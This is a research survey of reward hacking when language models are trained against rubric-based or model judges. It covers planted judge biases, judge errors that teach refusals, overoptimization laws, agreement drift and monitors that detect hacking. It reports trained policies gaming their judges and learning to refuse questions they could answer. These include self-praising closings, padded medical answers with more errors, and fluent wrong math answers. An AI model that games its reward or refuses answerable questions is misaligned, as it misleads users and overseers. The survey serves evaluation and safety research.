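Nobody would mistake a lone "{" for a good answer. But judges also overrate features that good responses often have, such as a polite closing line, and a policy can pick these up while it is still improving. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL that adds one such bias to a judge on purpose. The reward is

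J_biased = J_clean + α × b.

J_clean is the score, from 0 to 1, that an ordinary language-model judge gives a response after checking it against a rubric. A second judge looks only for the planted feature and sets b to 1 if the feature is there and 0 otherwise. The constant α is the size of the bonus, which was 0.5 in the main runs, so the feature was worth half the maximum rubric score.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on instruction-following prompts and, separately, on health questions. They planted one of four biases at a time, favouring certain words, a warm closing, a fixed three-part layout, or self-praise, where a response ends by claiming to have met every requirement.

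The researchers date the start of hacking from two signals. The first is the average gap between the biased and the clean reward. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 means that 20% of responses have the planted feature. The second is the share of top-scoring responses, those with a biased reward of at least 0.99, that have the feature. Hacking starts at the first step where both signals, smoothed over five steps, pass their thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, the researchers tried 12 pairs, from 0.08 and 15% up to 0.12 and 30%, and used the most common starting step.

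They also measured whether the feature went with good work early on, using only the first 60 steps, before any run had started hacking. They counted a response as good if its clean score was above 0.5, then divided the odds that a good response had the feature by the odds that any other response had it. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses than in the others.

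| Prompts | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (training step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warm closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Warm closing | not reported | no hacking |
| Health | Fixed layout | not reported | no hacking |

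If a feature the judge favors appears about as often in good responses as in poor ones, rewarding quality doesn't remove it, and the judge's bonus can spread it quickly. Early in training, self-praise appeared mostly in weak responses, so the part of the reward that tracked quality discouraged it. It still took over, but only after more than 450 steps. A developer who ended the run at step 300 would have seen no sign of this.

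The comparison covers only six runs, which differ in more than the odds ratio. The exposure results predict that a feature the policy seldom writes would also start late, so the comparison can't separate the effect of rarity from that of the odds ratio. Wang and colleagues point to rarity to explain why two settings showed no hacking. The judge had the same flaw on health questions and instruction-following prompts, but the bias toward warm closings took hold by step 68 on the former and never did on the latter, where such closings are unusual. The researchers expect that longer training would bring out the hacking, but they did not test this.

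A larger bonus makes a bias take hold earlier. On health questions, the bias toward certain words took hold at step 133 with α = 0.3 and at step 70 with α = 1. How fast a bias then spreads seems to depend on how easily the policy can produce it. When asked for each feature directly, Qwen3-4B produced the words every time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the fixed layout only 66% of the time. The layout was also the only bias that spread slowly after its onset, and changing α barely affected how fast it spread.

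The damage varied by benchmark and by bias. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, training on the clean reward raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while the three hacked runs ended between 23.7 and 27.3. On the health benchmark, clean training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The self-praise run fell to 36.1, but the runs whose rewards favored certain words and warm closings reached 44.4 and 43.2, respectively. Those two rewards were safe on this benchmark in the weak sense that quality did not fall, but both runs missed most of the improvement from clean training.

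The damage was much smaller on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that also uses a language-model judge. The self-praising model from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5, against 10.3 for the starting model and 8.5 for the one trained on the clean reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that its habits raised its score with that judge too.

In a small human check of the clean judge, two of the researchers used the same rubrics to rate responses from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. Any bias the clean judge already had counts as quality in these results. A planted bias is also simpler than a natural one because it adds a fixed bonus for one recognizable feature.

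Knowing the true onset let the researchers test whether hacking is visible in an ordinary training log. They built an agent that reads the prompts, responses, rubrics and overall scores, but not the split between clean reward and bonus. It compares early checkpoints with late ones, looks for a habit that has spread, and narrows down when the spread began. Its estimates of the onset were off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs. A simpler monitor, which examined samples from 16 evenly spaced steps one at a time, missed hacking in three of the six, probably because a stock closing phrase looks harmless unless compared with earlier output. All six runs contained hacking, so the test could not measure a false-alarm rate.

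### Single answers and kinds of question

A policy can add self-praise or a warm closing to any response. Many of a judge's errors are narrower, such as accepting one wrong date or rejecting one correct name, and they matter mainly if they change how the policy answers questions outside the training set. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used 814 training runs with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to study whether they do.

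The models had to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, and "I don't know" always scored 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward only when the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used 750 training questions and 120 GRPO steps, with a KL penalty. The researchers then tested each model on about 750 new questions.

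The judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct without seeing a reference answer. With the usual acceptance threshold of 0.5, a Qwen judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained on it learned to answer nearly everything. To teach a model when to abstain, the researchers had to raise the threshold. In the strictest setting, each judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained model's answers, which required a threshold of about 0.98 for the Qwen judge grading Llama. At that setting, the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, despite giving it a 0.96 probability of being correct.

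What a model learned from a judge's errors on single answers mostly did not carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained on it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points, about 9% as large. The result was even clearer with a grader designed to accept a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen effectively at random by a hash function. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers on the training questions but only 35–36% on new ones, as expected by chance.

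The judge's errors had a very different effect when they were concentrated on one kind of question. Among the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as the Ottoman Empire or Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 other questions about former-state capitals that it had answered correctly before. It still answered 99% of the questions about capitals of present-day countries.

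Strictness explains part of the loss. When Yue and Vance used the answer key with random rejections, at a rate that made the models abstain equally often, Llama gave up 50% of the former-state capitals and Qwen 19%. To isolate the effect of the twelve verdicts on former-state answers, they replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts. They set those twelve by hand and copied the other rejections from the Qwen judge at a more lenient setting, where it accepts as many answers as the answer key does. Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals when the list accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them all. The two versions of the list differed on 12 of 750 training questions, so their agreement with the truth across all 750 would differ by only 1.6 percentage points.

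The earlier arithmetic suggested that wrong rejections do little harm if the policy has another good response to the same prompt. But a question about a capital city usually has only one correct answer, and if the judge rejects it, "I don't know" earns more reward. A model that learns to say "I don't know" to one such question may also do so for similar ones, since it has to decide from the question alone whether answering will earn more reward.

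The trained models often went further than their judges. At the strictest setting, Llama refused 62–95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The model trained on it refused 89% and 5%, which is close to a rule of refusing only former states. The same effect can also remove errors. At the more lenient setting, the same judge rejected 44% of the correct former-state answers, but the models trained on it refused only 7%.

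The judges' errors changed whether the models answered but left their knowledge of the capitals mostly intact. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know" during generation, the Llama models trained on the four strict judges gave the correct capital for 95% of those they had refused, and the Qwen models did so for 90%.

Yue and Vance compare several kinds of grader error by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions.

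| Error in the grader | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers picked by a hash | 1% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Rejects correct answers because it is strict | 17–27% |
| Accepts wrong answers that all the judges accept | 26% |
| Accepts most long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejects most correct answers on certain types of question | 77–87% |

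The judge errors that carried over most to the trained model were tied to something the model could recognize in the question or in its own answer. Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances showed no clear difference in how much they carried over. A judge's preference for a certain form of answer can even help. One judge's preferences led Llama to answer one set of questions in full sentences, about twice as long as before, and it then got right about a third of the questions it had previously missed. But in a run without a KL penalty, a smaller model answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

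When a policy learns a persuasive way of writing, a judge can wrongly accept its answers to many different questions. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a policy on the combined verdict of three judges that saw no reference answer. The share of its wrong answers that the three judges together accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while its true accuracy did not change. A fourth judge, not used in training, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. The policy had probably learned something about presenting answers that it could apply to any question.

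The reassuring half of Yue and Vance's results depends on the KL penalty. Without it, between 22% and 94% of the models' answers to new questions changed, and in two Llama runs with a lenient judge, accuracy fell from 75% to 39%. Their findings also come from short factual answers, and they built the list of capitals after noticing the judges' rejections in the training data. They could not test the effect on open-ended requests because the judges' wrong rejections there didn't cluster in particular categories. The effect also appeared on new questions that asked which country a place is in. Of those that the untrained model had answered confidently and correctly, Llama models trained on strict judges refused to answer 83%, against 42% with random rejections and 3% with the answer key.

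### What averages and juries miss

A developer who watched only average scores would have missed the loss of correct answers about capitals. At the more lenient setting, Llama trained with two of the four judges had reference scores of 81.0 and 81.9 out of 100, slightly above the untrained model's 80.7, and gave about a third as many wrong answers as under the default threshold. Both judges were safe by the weak definition, but Llama had stopped answering 42% and 38% of the former-state capitals that it used to get right. Individual runs ranged from 10% to 68%.

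Abstention rates also hide the loss, because a strict judge mostly changes which questions the model refuses. At the strictest setting, models trained on judges refused 25.5 of every 100 new questions despite knowing the answers. Models trained with random rejections did so for 26.6, at the same overall abstention rate. Only a breakdown by kind of question showed that the models trained on judges had concentrated their refusals in a few categories.

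Using more judges at the same strictness didn't help. Yue and Vance combined five judges by majority vote and again set the thresholds so that the group accepted 35% of the untrained model's answers. This jury separated right answers from wrong ones better than any of its members, yet it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state training answers. After training on it, Qwen gave up 85% of the former-state capitals and Llama gave up 95%. The judges came from different developers but tended to reject the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer on this dataset, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A more lenient jury rejected only two or four of the twelve, but the researchers didn't train on it.

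An answer key can cause similar trouble. On one dataset, the key used a few short reference strings and rejected 37–39% of the answers that a more careful audit counted as right. These errors occurred on all kinds of questions, and the models learned to refuse in general. After training, Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and in four of six runs Qwen answered "I don't know" to everything.

A reward with no judge did nearly as well on average as the real answer key. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, the reward treated that answer as correct, and otherwise it rewarded only "I don't know". Across six combinations of model and dataset, models trained this way scored on average 0.2 points below those trained with the real answer key. They refused 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former-state capitals, far fewer than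 under the strict judges. The method mainly teaches a model to act on its own confidence in a single attempt, so it inherits any overconfidence. Qwen was overconfident on one dataset, where answers with at least 20 matching samples were often wrong, and it scored 3.4 points below the Qwen model trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching samples closed the gap, but the researchers needed labelled answers to know that 20 was too low.

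## How agreement changes as training proceeds

Researchers can follow one error through a training run by planting a known flaw in the judge. Nobody has a list of an ordinary judge's errors, but a developer can still measure how well the judge agrees with humans as training proceeds. Training software saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. The developer can sample new responses from each checkpoint, have humans and the judge rate them, and recompute agreement. Drift is the change in agreement over the run.

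A(π) is the judge's agreement with humans on responses drawn from policy π. Developers measure a validation score once, and it is at best an estimate of A(π₀), the agreement for the starting policy. Drift after t steps is A(πₜ) − A(π₀). The judge usually stays fixed during a run, so any drift comes from changes in the responses. Agreement can also rise, for instance if the policy learns to state its answers more clearly. Human ratings at every checkpoint are expensive, so most studies of drift measure agreement with a stronger model instead, and that model's errors become part of the measurement.

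### The reference score rises, then falls

In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized a policy against each small model, by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the large model's score as the reference.

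As KL divergence grew, the small model's score kept climbing, while the reference score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the reference score R, measured from the starting policy:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast further optimization erodes the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at e times its peak distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. A run can therefore remain safe, in the weak sense that quality is no lower than at the start, long after the developer should have stopped it.

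Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. Its predictions held in a new experiment that went up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger reward models had a smaller β. More labels also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its reference score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty acted like stopping training early, because the reference score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point.

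One result supports using a one-time validation score. Reward models with the same validation loss, a measure of how badly they predicted held-out labels, reached similar reference scores under best-of-1,000 selection, whether model size or the amount of data accounted for the loss. Gao and colleagues called this weak evidence. The held-out labels came from the same source as the training labels, which made this a better validation sample than most developers have.

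The formula also estimates how much fresh labels help. Suppose the developer splits the run into k equal stages and trains a new reward model on the current policy's responses before each one. If α and β stay the same, the final reference score rises by β × d × log k. The researchers derived this from the fit and did not test it.

Later work has found the same decline in methods that train no reward model and instead adjust the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's win rates as the reference score. The formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve.

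Aouad and colleagues added the amount of preference data to the law. In their formula, the gain in reference score grows as the square root of whichever is smaller, K or log M, where K is the KL divergence the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Log M limits the gain because M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 2M responses lies about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average.

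A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the reference in tests of the law, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97–99% of the variation. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the cap by only about 12%. Beyond log M, extra KL divergence brings no gain and risks a loss. The law describes a reward limited by too little data, so it doesn't help with a judge that misreads certain responses no matter how many it sees.

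### Rubric training with a weak and a strong judge

These experiments tracked two scores, and the reward was a small trained model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring drift in a language-model judge. The researchers, from Scale AI, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

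The researchers trained with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, in four main runs. A panel of three stronger models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the same responses against the same rubrics, for measurement only. Before training, the researchers compared each judge with the panel's majority vote on the starting policy's responses to 1,000 prompts in each subject. This is about as close as a validation sample can get to the policy the developer will train.

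| Judge and subject | Agreement before training | False positives, as a share of all criteria | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

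The researchers use the exploitation rate to measure what the policy is learning at a given point in training. Every 25 steps, they collected the policy's responses to 300 test prompts and identified the criteria that the judge marked as met but had not marked as met 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject.

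The last two columns of the table have different denominators, which explains most of the fourfold gap between GPT-4o-mini's offline error rate and its starting exploitation rate in medicine. The offline column divides by all criteria, including the many that the judge correctly marked as not met. The panel gave the starting medical policy a score of about 0.25, so it accepted roughly a quarter of the criteria. GPT-4o-mini must then have credited about 28%, and about 36% of those credits were wrong. The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B gives 18%. Both estimates are rough, because the weighting and the panel's voting rule differ between the two measures, but they are close to the starting exploitation rates. In science, the calculation for GPT-4o-mini gives 44%, against a measured 63%. The offline check therefore found most of the initial problem in medicine, but it did not predict the later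 rise to 65%.

The exploitation rate can rise because the policy learns to trigger the judge's errors, or because it runs out of real improvements, so that wrong credits make up a larger share of the new ones. Both probably happened with the weak judge. In the medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. By the panel's scoring, the run was still safe in the weak sense, as was the science run, where the score rose from 0.30 to 0.35.

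HealthBench, an outside benchmark, showed the same pattern. It scores medical conversations against physician-written rubrics, and the researchers ran 1,000 of its 5,000 examples at regular checkpoints, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. When training with the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. That is a loss of about a fifth of the gain, although the paper's text puts it at a quarter. When training with the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was 0.316 at the end. Larger policies also exploited a weak judge. In medical runs with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

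The panel stands in for human experts, so the researchers also compared all the models with experts' pass-or-fail labels, about 3,200 in each subject. They used macro-F1, which averages a model's scores on passes and on fails so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, within that range, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Mahmoud and colleagues treat their exploitation rates as a lower bound because the rates count only criteria that the whole panel rejects. But the panel's unanimous rejections matched the experts' fails with a macro-F1 of only about 80, so experts would have passed some of the criteria counted as exploited.

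To find out what kind of mistakes the policy was exploiting, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, along with the judge's and the panel's explanations, and asked it to describe the structural error. A smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types:

- Partial satisfaction (36.0%): the criterion has several parts, and the judge accepts a response that meets only some of them, such as two symptoms where the rubric requires three.
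- Implicit content (34.6%): the response never makes the required statement, or leaves out the reason for it, and the judge fills it in from context.
- Imprecise matching (29.4%): the judge accepts a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Training seems to have multiplied errors that the judges were already making at the start. However, the instructions for describing the errors ruled out any mention of subject matter, so these categories would not show a shift towards particular medical claims.

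Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a way to detect the stall without using a panel. At each checkpoint, they added the rubric to the policy's prompt and sampled ten responses to each question. They computed the average log-probability per token that the policy assigned to each response, first given only the question and then given the rubric as well. The self-internalization gap is the first average minus the second. It is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. With its sign reversed, the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's responses with and without the rubric.

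Under the weak judges, the gap stopped narrowing midway through the run, at about the time the panel's score peaked, while the training reward kept climbing to the end. The gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 in every run, but two series that trend the same way for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway. The timing is better evidence, because the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score in all four runs.

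The practical benefit of using the gap was small here. In the medical runs with the weak judge, at three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score out of 100, while stopping at the training reward's peak lost between 0.45 and 1.81. The gap also depends on the rubric, so it can't detect a fault in the rubric.

### What the criteria leave out

The medical run with GPT-OSS-120B had looked successful until this point, with high agreement, a flat exploitation rate and a rising HealthBench score. The panel of three models then compared the final policy's answers with the starting policy's on 500 medical prompts. It preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when it did not.

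In the comparison without a rubric, the panel rated several qualities of the responses from 1 to 7. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80, and the overall rating from 4.91 to 3.89. All three panel members agreed on the direction of these changes. Responses grew from about 2,100 to about 5,800 characters and contained more incorrect claims.

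The rubrics are the likely cause. About 90% of their weight went to things a response should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a warning to see a doctor. Less than 9% went to things it should avoid or get right. Rubric writers can list the facts that a good answer includes, but not every way an answer can be wrong, padded or off the point. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to contain and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for things to avoid or get right. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would remove the problem.

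Agreement on each criterion does not measure any of this. A judge that matched human experts on every criterion would still have rewarded the longer answers, because the rubric gave no marks for leaving things out. A stronger judge did reduce the damage. In the medical runs, the panel's overall rating without a rubric fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. By this measure, none of the four runs was safe, even in the weak sense.

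There are reasons to be cautious about that verdict. When rating without a rubric, the panel was instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. This is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of response that rubric training produced. On HealthBench prompts, the panel's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, while the HealthBench score rose. No doctor compared the two policies' answers, so it is unknown which a doctor would prefer.

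### Changes between checkpoints, prompt by prompt

All these figures are averages over hundreds of prompts. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) followed individual prompts from one checkpoint to the next in a much smaller system, with policies about the size of GPT-2. The training reward came from a reward model trained on human preferences. Two external judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each response for helpfulness from 1 to 10. For each of 64 prompts, Abahana checked whether the training reward and the Anthropic judge's rating had gone up or down since the previous checkpoint, and labeled each combination. This gave 1,920 transitions across all the training settings.

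| | Judge's rating rises | Judge's rating falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Training reward rises** | 100 (stable alignment) | 127 (reward hacking) |
| **Training reward falls** | 122 (proxy under-alignment) | 99 (optimization collapse) |

In the other 1,472 transitions, one or both scores did not change. In one of the reward-hacking cases, the policy first answered a question about tax software by recommending H&R Block and TurboTax, and later by inventing products called UberTax and LyftTax. The training reward went up, while the Anthropic judge's rating fell from 6 to 2 and the OpenAI judge's fell from 7 to 4.

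Reward hacking made up 6.6% of all transitions. It was most common under aggressive reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, where it made up 37 of 256 transitions. It never occurred in the comparison settings, where the policy either learned directly from preference pairs or only imitated human examples.

However, the four counts in the table are almost equal. When both scores changed, they moved in the same direction only 44% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected by chance. Either the reward model barely tracked helpfulness on individual prompts, or the ratings were too noisy to show it, since each judge rated each response only once. Many of the 127 cases could therefore be due to chance. Abahana took it as a sign that failures cluster on certain prompts that 38 of the 64 prompts showed reward hacking more than once, but about 38 would do so if the 127 cases were spread across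 the prompts at random.

Abahana also classified 31 transitions by the average scores of whole checkpoints, and only four counted as reward hacking. In 3 of the 12 settings, the averages showed no reward hacking although individual prompts did. One of these settings had 12 cases among 128 prompt-level transitions. If some of the 127 cases are noise, a few would appear in almost any setting with enough prompts. The evidence better supports the conclusion that a checkpoint average can hide movements in opposite directions. This is how the models in the factual-question experiments lost the ability to name the capitals of former states while their average scores held up.

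A simple statistical model that used only information from before each transition could partly predict which transitions would be reward hacking. It caught 79% of the cases in a held-out test, but five out of six of its alarms were false. Its strongest predictor was a high previous rating from the judge, and high ratings tend to fall at the next measurement regardless of training.

### Judges whose agreement held

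The strong judge's flat exploitation rate is the best evidence that drift is not inevitable. In the GPT-OSS-120B runs, with a 7-billion-parameter policy, a KL penalty and fewer than 500 steps, the judge's new credits were about as reliable at the end as at the beginning, and the panel's rubric score rose along with the training reward. These runs partly support the argument that drift happens to poor judges, and that a developer who picks a judge with 92% agreement can rely on that figure for the whole run.

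But agreement can still drift somewhat when the exploitation rate is flat. If a judge credits 27% of criteria at first and 42% later, and 18% of its credits are wrong throughout, its false positives grow from about 5% of all criteria to nearly 8%. The runs also ended while the policy was still improving, or had only just stopped, so they don't show what the judge would have rewarded once real improvements ran out. Each combination of judge and subject had only one training run. Comparing two judges also can't establish that agreement caused the difference, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that judges with similar agreement scores could have opposite effects in training.

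Agreement can even improve during training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) trained models to answer short factual questions, using a judge (Qwen2.5-72B) that saw the correct answer. The judge agreed with human annotators on 89 of 100 responses sampled before training and 95 of 100 sampled after. All of its errors were rejections of correct answers, and there may have been fewer after training because the models gave more definite answers. The judge accepted none of the 44 wrong answers in the first sample or the 36 in the second. With only 36 cases, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 8%, but there was no sign that the policy had learned to fool the judge.

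Stronger judges can still become much less reliable during training when they don't have the correct answer. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school math problems, using eight judges in 12 pairings of policy and judge. The judges saw only the problem and the proposed solution. Before training, Wang set an acceptance threshold for each pairing at which the judge accepted 80% of correct answers, then tracked the share of wrong answers that passed it.

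That share rose in all 12 pairings. For the best judge, Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 16% to 47% with the smaller policy and from 22% to 54% with the larger one. For the other judges, it ended between 76% and 99%. The wrong answers were mostly fluent. In one that the best judge accepted, every step was correct until the last, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training accepted fewer wrong answers after it, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across the 12 judge-policy pairings. However, the pairings share judges and policies, and the uncertainty in this correlation is wide.

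Two differences probably explain why the best judge here drifted while GPT-OSS-120B did not. Wang used no KL penalty, and the policies had little left to learn. When an answer key replaced the judge in the same training recipe, the larger policy's accuracy rose by only about 5 points, and the smaller one's gain was too small to detect. A policy that can gain little reward by improving its answers will start exploiting the judge's errors sooner, as in the worked example once the bad responses have gone. Changing the training set-up may also reduce this drift. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training with debate between models maintained the judge's performance under reinforcement learning.

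With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat for both policies. Training against this judge was therefore safe in the weak sense that it didn't lower accuracy, even though the judge had come to accept about half of the wrong answers.

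## Whether a higher agreement score predicts a better trained model

A developer choosing among several judges wants to know whether the one with the highest agreement score will train the best model. Psychologists call this a question of predictive validity, like whether an entrance exam predicts later grades. In the Scale AI experiments, the judge with 92% agreement trained better models than the judge with 76–83%, but two judges are too few to establish a trend.

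A proper test requires training the same policy against each of many judges with the same recipe, then scoring the trained models with something other than the judges. This takes a lot of compute: in a study by Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, a single training run with a judge that reasons before scoring used 64 GPUs for about five days. Studies therefore cover few judges, and most score the trained models with a stand-in for human raters, such as a stronger model or an answer key.

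### Rank correlations across many reward models

Wen and colleagues ran such a test in 2024, using trained reward models instead of prompted judges. Each of their ten reward models served in turn as the reference for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. In each pair, the non-reference model was the imperfect reward, and the researchers measured its accuracy on RewardBench, a public collection of preference pairs. They measured the outcome as a share of the achievable gain, which is the rise in reference score when a Llama policy is optimized against the imperfect reward, divided by the rise when the same policy is optimized against the reference.

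More accurate rewards tended to produce better policies, but accuracy and outcome were only loosely related. Their Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.75 under best-of-1,280 selection and 0.61 under PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The researchers also tested how well a developer would do by picking the most accurate reward. They ranked the resulting policy against the others and averaged one divided by its rank, so a pick that always came first would score 1. The most accurate reward scored 0.63 under best-of-n selection and 0.52 under PPO, compared with about 0.31 for a random pick among nine.

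These correlations are not very stable. In a later comparison of KL penalties, PPO with no penalty gave a correlation of 0.48, down from the earlier 0.61, even though the reward models were the same. The correlation rose to 0.67 with a moderate penalty and fell to 0.63 with a larger one. The rise fits the earlier point that an agreement figure applies best to a policy that stays near its starting point.

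Wen and colleagues found no consistent advantage in drawing the validation sample from the policy itself, though one would expect such a sample to predict best. Under best-of-n selection, accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of 0.64 with the outcome, compared with 0.70 for responses from Vicuna, an unrelated model. Under PPO, the correlations were 0.65 for the policy's responses and 0.53 for Vicuna's. The quality of the compared responses mattered more. Under PPO, the most predictive test pairs contained a highly rated response and a middling one, probably because a strongly optimized policy writes mostly highly rated responses.

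How well accuracy predicted the outcome also depended on the subject of the prompts. Under best-of-n selection, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics, compared with 0.29 for accuracy on ordinary chat prompts. Under PPO, even accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with that outcome.

The correlation was also much weaker among reward models that differed only in the amount of training data than among models of different sizes. Wen and colleagues suspect that the models in the first group were too similar in accuracy. Any correlation shrinks when the candidates have nearly the same score, as when a developer is choosing among judges that all agree with humans 85–90% of the time.

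Two other studies are more favourable to offline scores. In one, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models against different reward models and had the public vote on the results on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers. They looked for offline metrics that predicted the votes and built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, around them. Plain accuracy on a large set of human preferences was among the useful predictors. Both that accuracy score and the measure of the trained models come from human judgements, but the experiment is so expensive that it can cover only a limited number of reward models.

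*RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to the benchmark that Wen and colleagues used, compared reward models' scores with results from best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. Higher scores roughly predicted better results among weak reward models, but the benefit levelled off among stronger ones. Some policies also got worse when the reward model was a poor match for them, and a single score for the reward model doesn't measure that match.

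### Flat rewards and exploitable rewards

An accurate reward can produce little improvement without making the model worse. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the reward has low variance, meaning that its scores differ little across the responses the policy writes, however accurate the reward is. A less accurate reward with more variance can therefore produce a better model in the same number of steps. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward that works well for one model can give nearly identical scores to all of another model's responses.

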